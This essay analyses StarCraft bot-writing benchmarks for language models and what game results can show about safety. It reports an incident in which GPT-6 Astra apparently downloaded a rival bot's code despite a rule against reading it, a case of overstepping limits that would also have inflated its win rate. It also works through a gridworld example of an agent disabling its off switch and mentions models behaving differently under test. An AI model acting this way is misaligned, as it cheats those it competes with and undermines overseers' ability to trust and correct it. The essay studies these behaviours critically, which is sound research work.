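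A neutral harness is fair in that it gives every model the same tools. But companies design their models and coding tools to work together, and a model may do badly with tools it isn't used to. Testing each model in its own company's harness gives a result closer to what a customer would get, but makes it harder to tell whether the model or the software around it produced the result. For example, each harness has to shorten the model's record of its work when the record gets too long. If one harness keeps the reason for a lost practice game and another discards it, the second model may repeat the mistake however well it reasons.

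Higher effort also reduces the number of changes a model can make within a fixed time limit. A model that reasons for ten minutes before each change can make at most six changes in the hour, while one that reasons for two minutes can make up to 30 and test many of them. Raising effort from high to maximum may therefore have helped some models and harmed others.

The scoring changed too. In version 0.1, McPheeters estimated Elo ratings from all the games between 62 bots. He then used each model's average rating to calculate G, its expected win rate against the reference bots, and scaled it as

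score = 100 × (G(model) − G(weakest)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest)),

where "weakest" is the weakest demonstration bot. Suppose the expected win rates are 15% for the weakest bot, 85% for Stardust and 43% for a model. The model scores 100 × 28/70 = 40, although it would win 43% of its games. Stardust scores 100 by definition, even though it sometimes loses. In version 0.2 a score of 100 would mean winning every game, so nobody should compare a model's two scores directly.

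The new method's advantage is that a win rate against fixed opponents, unlike an Elo rating, doesn't change when new language models join the test. The drawback is that the models' bots no longer play each other. Those games were the only part of the test where a bot met opponents that its author had never practised against.

To find out why Opus 5.5 lost ground, McPheeters could run it and Astra in both harnesses at both effort levels, and score every run the same way. The eight combinations would take 40 one-hour runs, which would cost little compared with almost any experiment on AlphaStar.

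Records of the runs suggest that some models also do better because they practice more against strong opponents. In version 0.2, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these opponents early, while their own bots were still losing to them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them.

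Practising against strong opponents probably helps, because a loss to Stardust can reveal weaknesses that a demonstration bot would never exploit. But a model that programs well may also choose harder practice because its bot is already improving quickly. Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so hard practice isn't essential. A direct test would be to give all the models the same practice schedule and check whether the gaps between their scores shrink.

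### How much nine models can show

StarSkirmish would be more interesting if its scores predicted how well a model does other difficult work. In September, McPheeters reported strong correlations with four public coding benchmarks and argued that StarSkirmish was more than a novelty. By October, the scores had little relation to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, and no longer closely followed Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. They still followed Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks.

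McPheeters uses Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and no models are tied, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 if both rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With nine models, n × (n² − 1) is 720, so ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/120.

A single model can therefore change ρ a great deal. A model ranked first on one benchmark and last on the other has a d² of 64, which lowers ρ by 0.53. Two models that each differ by five places together lower it by 0.42. McPheeters reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top of Terminal-Bench and near the bottom of StarSkirmish. Those two could account for most of the lost correlation, and Muse Wonder Full was new in version 0.2.

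The correlation (ρ) with the Artificial Analysis index was 0.26. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. To be significant at the 5% level, ρ has to be about 0.7 with nine models and nearly 0.8 with only the seven that had WeirdML scores. Even these thresholds are too low, because they treat the models as independent. Four of the nine come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and models from the same company share much of their training and use the same harness.

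McPheeters suggests that companies may have tuned their models for the most popular benchmarks, while results on less familiar tests of long and difficult coding tasks still agree with each other. This is plausible, since companies have obvious reasons to do it. But the change between versions could also come from the new harnesses, the different set of models or chance. Running StarSkirmish on 20 or 30 old and new models from many companies would test his explanation much better.

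### More time and newer models

An hour is short for a model that can work on a program for days. McPheeters also runs a contest called Hillclimb, in which Astra and Opus 5.5 improve their bots while moving up through five levels of opponents. According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, Hillclimb has no one-hour limit, and its last opponents are Stardust and PurpleWave. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that McPheeters removed code that Astra had copied from Stardust, and that Astra then beat high-level bots and had only the human-written bot Pluto left to play.

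This suggests that the hour was a serious limitation, but it is weak evidence of how good Astra's own bot became. Infobae gives no number of games or win rates, and a model may still use ideas from a rival's code after losing the copy it downloaded. A better comparison would give each model one, ten and 100 hours without internet access and plot how often its bot beat Stardust. If the curve levelled off after ten hours, time would not be the main obstacle.

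Newer models may also do better. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, a month after version 0.2 of StarSkirmish. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That result is weak evidence of how well it writes StarCraft code. A lower cost per run would not by itself raise a StarSkirmish score, because the benchmark has a one-hour limit but no spending limit.

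Full matches also make it hard to see what a better model has improved at. *Beyond All Reason* (2026) proposes a test for models that can process images, using another real-time strategy game. It combines full games, including team games, with small scenarios that each isolate one ability. Similar scenarios for Brood War could test separately whether a model notices an attack in time, keeps its factories working and waits until it has an army. Waiting was one of the things that Swerdlow's agents did worst, even though it needs no fast reactions.

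## What winning at StarCraft says about safe behaviour

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first victories in January 2019, it also suggested that the training methods might help make AI safe. The team wrote that AI systems can go wrong in many ways, and that StarCraft professionals had always found it easy to provoke such mistakes. They claimed that league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". They hoped for similar benefits in safety-critical fields such as energy, where a system must handle rare, complicated situations.

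For example, one agent could run a simulated power grid while another looked for combinations of storms, broken lines and sudden demand that cause a blackout. Engineers can list many dangerous combinations, but a trained adversary might find some that nobody had thought of, as the one that attacked KataGo did in Go. The first agent would then practise on these cases until it could handle them.

The exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents harder to beat, but DeepMind's claim of "least likely to go wrong" was too strong even in January 2019. On the day DeepMind published it, Komincz beat a new agent by repeating one trick with a transport.

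The argument also has a more basic problem, which is that an exploiter earns its reward by beating the main agent, so it has no incentive to find bad behaviour that doesn't lose games. Suppose the grid agent's score is the share of total demand it meets, and it keeps that score high by always cutting off the same small town first. An adversary rewarded for lowering the score would not expose this habit.

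### Scores the agent never receives

Safety researchers had already proposed tests for this kind of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents caused by badly designed AI systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. It suggests giving an agent a simple task, such as moving a block, in a space full of vases and checking whether the agent avoids them without being told to.

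Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind developed eight tests of this sort in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), each on a small grid where the agent moves one square at a time. In half of the tests, the researchers judge the agent by a second score that it never receives.

In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and the hidden score also deducts 10 for a stuck box.

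| Route | Steps | Reward the agent learns from | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Keep the box movable | 7 | 43 | 43 |

An agent that learns only from the reward will choose the corner, although the researchers prefer the other route. Leike and colleagues tried two leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, and neither did satisfactorily on the eight tests.

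Leike and colleagues argued that designers often leave something important out of a reward, so it is useful to know what an agent does when that happens. Such a test may still seem unfair, because it judges the agent by a standard that nobody gave it. With a language model, testers can avoid this objection by stating the rule in words and leaving it out of the score.

### What a StarCraft match leaves out

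AlphaStar's matches had only one score, the result, and five features of the game make that result a poor guide to safety.

StarCraft defines winning precisely, and DeepMind could use that definition as the reward. For most real tasks, designers have to write a substitute that only roughly matches what they want. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft agents went wrong with such a substitute when they learned from the running score. One of the gridworld tests rewards an agent for every tomato plant it sees as watered, and the agent can make all the plants look watered by putting a bucket over its head. A safety test needs both an imperfect reward like this and a separate measure of what the designer wanted.

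Mistakes in StarCraft do no real-world harm. DeepMind's 2019 post describes a strategy of sacrificing two Oracles (Protoss aircraft) to disrupt the opponent's workers. This can be a good trade because the Oracles have no value outside the match. AlphaStar could also learn by losing. If each agent practised for about 1,100 years at 11 minutes a game, it played some 50 million games, many against opponents chosen because they were likely to beat it. A safety test should count the harm an agent does while learning and treat some losses as permanent, so that later successes can't make up for them.

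If AlphaStar orders a tank without enough minerals, the game rejects the order. No agent can break such a rule, so AlphaStar's compliance is no evidence that it would follow a rule it could break. A safety test needs a rule that the agent knows, can break and would benefit from breaking. "AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a test that comes close to this. A supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present, while a score hidden from the agent penalizes the shortcut every time.

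Nobody tries to stop AlphaStar or change its instructions during a match, so it has no opportunity to resist. In the gridworld that tests for resistance, a square on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time, and pressing a button elsewhere prevents this. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each step deducts one point, and a stopped agent gets nothing. If the direct route takes ten steps, the agent earns 40 points half the time, or 20 on average. If pressing the button adds four steps, the agent earns 36 every time, so it gets more reward on average by disabling its off switch. A safety test has to include such interruptions and check whether the agent accepts them when they lower its reward.

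**Legitimate deception.** A player who hides a Dark Shrine or fakes an attack is playing well, and AlphaStar had nobody it was obliged to tell the truth. The gridworld tests don't cover honesty either, because their agents couldn't report anything to anyone. A test of honesty needs a person who relies on what the agent reports. For instance, the organiser of a bot-writing contest could ask a language model where the code for its bot came from. Testers could check whether the model answered truthfully, while its bot remained free to deceive opponents in the game.

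DeepMind didn't test AlphaStar for any of these things. The lack of tests doesn't suggest that AlphaStar was unsafe, and its win rate isn't evidence either way.

League training might still help if researchers rewarded exploiters for getting the main agent to break a rule or mislead its operator, rather than for beating it. But they would need a reliable way to detect such behaviour. If the detector missed some violations, the main agent could learn to commit those and avoid only the ones that were detected.

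### The copied bot

In October 2026, a language model reportedly broke a rule that the software did not enforce. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were competing in Hillclimb, the longer StarSkirmish contest. Bauer reports that the models could practise against established bots, but the rules expressly forbade reading the bots' source code.

On 2 October, Astra's bot was facing opponents in tier A, the second-highest level. McPheeters wrote that Astra "just cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust", in a post reproduced in La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft*. He then restored an earlier version of Astra's code to keep Stardust from contaminating it, and let the run continue. A few hours later, he said Astra could now beat top-tier bots (Kotzer, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*).

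Astra played the human-written bot Pluto in a live broadcast on 4 October. That day, McPheeters asked online whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and two hours later he wrote that it could not, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). Given the timing, the opponent in those games was probably Pluto. If Astra's bot lost 1,000 games in a row, the 95% upper bound on its chance of winning a game is about 0.3%, so without Stardust's code it was still far from the best human-written bots.

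Version 0.2 of the StarSkirmish benchmark followed on 15 October. McPheeters turned off the coding tools' web search and web fetch functions and gave the models no other internet access, so a model taking this test can't download a rival's code. He doesn't mention the incident or give a reason for the change, and the benchmark is separate from Hillclimb, so the two may be unrelated.

### What people saw and what they inferred

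Many outlets covered the story, but the number of articles adds little to the evidence because most of their reporting comes from McPheeters's posts and one by Rod Breslau, an esports journalist who was watching. The accounts differ on what Astra did with the copy. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*, for example, describes Stardust playing in place of Astra's own bot, while Bauer describes Astra adding Stardust's code to its own work.

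| Claim | Main source |
|---|---|
| Astra downloaded Stardust | McPheeters, on the day |
| Stardust played in place of Astra's bot | Kotzer, Clubic and Playtech |
| Astra added Stardust's code to its own | Bauer |
| The rules forbade reading opponents' code | Bauer |
| Astra was frustrated | McPheeters and Breslau |

There is good evidence for the download. McPheeters was running the contest, could inspect Astra's code and acted on what he found. His decision to restore an older version also suggests that Stardust had got into Astra's project in some form. The ban on reading source code is less certain because the evidence for it comes from Bauer's report, and the exact wording of Astra's instructions matters a lot.

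The reports describe a series of losses followed by a download, and calling Astra "frustrated" is an interpretation that connects them with an emotion. Playtech points out that there is no evidence Astra was angry and suggests it had instead found an efficient way to reach its goal. That is also an inference, though a more modest one. Astra may have been looking for ideas about how to beat its opponents and come across a complete bot.

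The rule may also have dropped out of Astra's working record. In version 0.2 of the benchmark, the software condenses a model's record when it reaches about 250,000 tokens. If Hillclimb's software was similar, it may have condensed Astra's record many times over the longer run, and one of the summaries could have left out the ban. Losing track of the rules would still be a safety problem, but repeating them might fix it.

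Saying that Astra "cheated" is easier to defend than saying it was "frustrated", because an entry that contains a rival's code breaks the rules whatever the reason. But people usually call something cheating only when the player knows the rule, and the reports don't show that Astra still had the rule available when it downloaded Stardust.

### How much one run can show

The incident is good evidence that Astra can do this kind of thing when it has internet access and is losing, but almost no evidence of how often it does. By the method used earlier for match results, one case in one run gives a 95% lower bound of 5%, so Astra might copy a rival's code in one run out of twenty or in nearly all of them. Even that bound is too high, because a run in which the model simply kept programming would not have made the news.

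For the same reason, the contest doesn't show that Astra is more likely to copy code than Opus 5.5. The articles report no copying by Opus, but that result also comes from just one run.

Playtech and Clubic connect the incident with other cases from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations website. These cases make it less likely that Astra's download was an isolated event. But they involved different tasks, and reporters chose them because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such incidents happen either.

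To find out why models copy, researchers would have to repeat the contest many times, changing one condition at a time. In some runs the rule would appear only at the start, and in others the software would repeat it every hour. Some models would face opponents they could beat, and others would face opponents they kept losing to. Copying should be more common against the stronger opponents if losing makes it more likely, and less common with hourly reminders if models copy because they forget the rule. With about 60 runs in each condition, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between copying in 10% of runs and in 30%.

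### What the win rate would have recorded

If McPheeters had looked only at results, he could easily have mistaken the copying for progress. Suppose Astra's own bot won 20% of its games against tier A and Stardust won 80%. Swapping in Stardust would have raised Astra's win rate by 60 percentage points, the kind of gain a contest about improving a bot is meant to reward. As Clubic notes, those victories would have belonged to Nielsen, Stardust's author.

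A second score, like the hidden ones in the gridworlds, would have caught it. The software could log every download and measure how much of each entry matches the code of known bots. This wouldn't take much computing. However, a model that rewrote Stardust's code would be harder to catch than one that copied the files.

The copying also affected someone outside the game, because Nielsen's licence for *Stardust* restricts the use of modified copies in competitions. The harm was small, since McPheeters removed the code quickly, and a PC Gamer article quoted by Slashdot called the copying "innocuous in isolation". But a win rate would not have measured the harm to Nielsen even if it had been serious.

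### The case for rules an agent can break

For Bauer, the incident shows why tests like this are interesting, because Astra could use tools, do research and change its approach without asking anyone, as well as answer questions. Such a contest is also a low-risk way to find out whether an agent keeps to its rules. Strong opponents give it a reason to break them, copied code is fairly easy to recognise, and the organiser can undo the damage by restoring a file. Researchers could run the contest 60 times, but nobody would let an untested agent manage a real power grid as a test.

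Cutting off the internet is the right choice for a benchmark that measures programming, because a copied bot makes the score meaningless. But it also makes the benchmark less useful for judging safe behaviour. A model that can't copy Stardust gives no evidence of restraint by not copying it, just as AlphaStar gave no evidence of honesty by not spending minerals it didn't have.

Testers could keep the benefits of both arrangements by giving each model an offline folder of Stardust's source code, telling the model not to open it, and recording whether it does. Any run where the model opened the folder would count as a violation and be left out of the programming score.

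The main doubt is whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour elsewhere. A model may break the rules of a StarCraft contest more readily than those of a hospital, or behave unusually well because it detects that it is being tested. Developers could also train a model to stop copying StarCraft bots while leaving its behaviour in other tasks unchanged, a fix as narrow as the repairs to KataGo.

Researchers could test whether behaviour in StarCraft predicts behaviour elsewhere by placing the same forbidden folder in several very different tasks, such as writing a bot, repairing accounting software and controlling a simulated grid. The game would be a useful early warning if the models that opened the folder most often in StarCraft also did so in the other tasks. If the rankings had little in common, a good record in StarCraft would be no reason to trust a model with accounting software.
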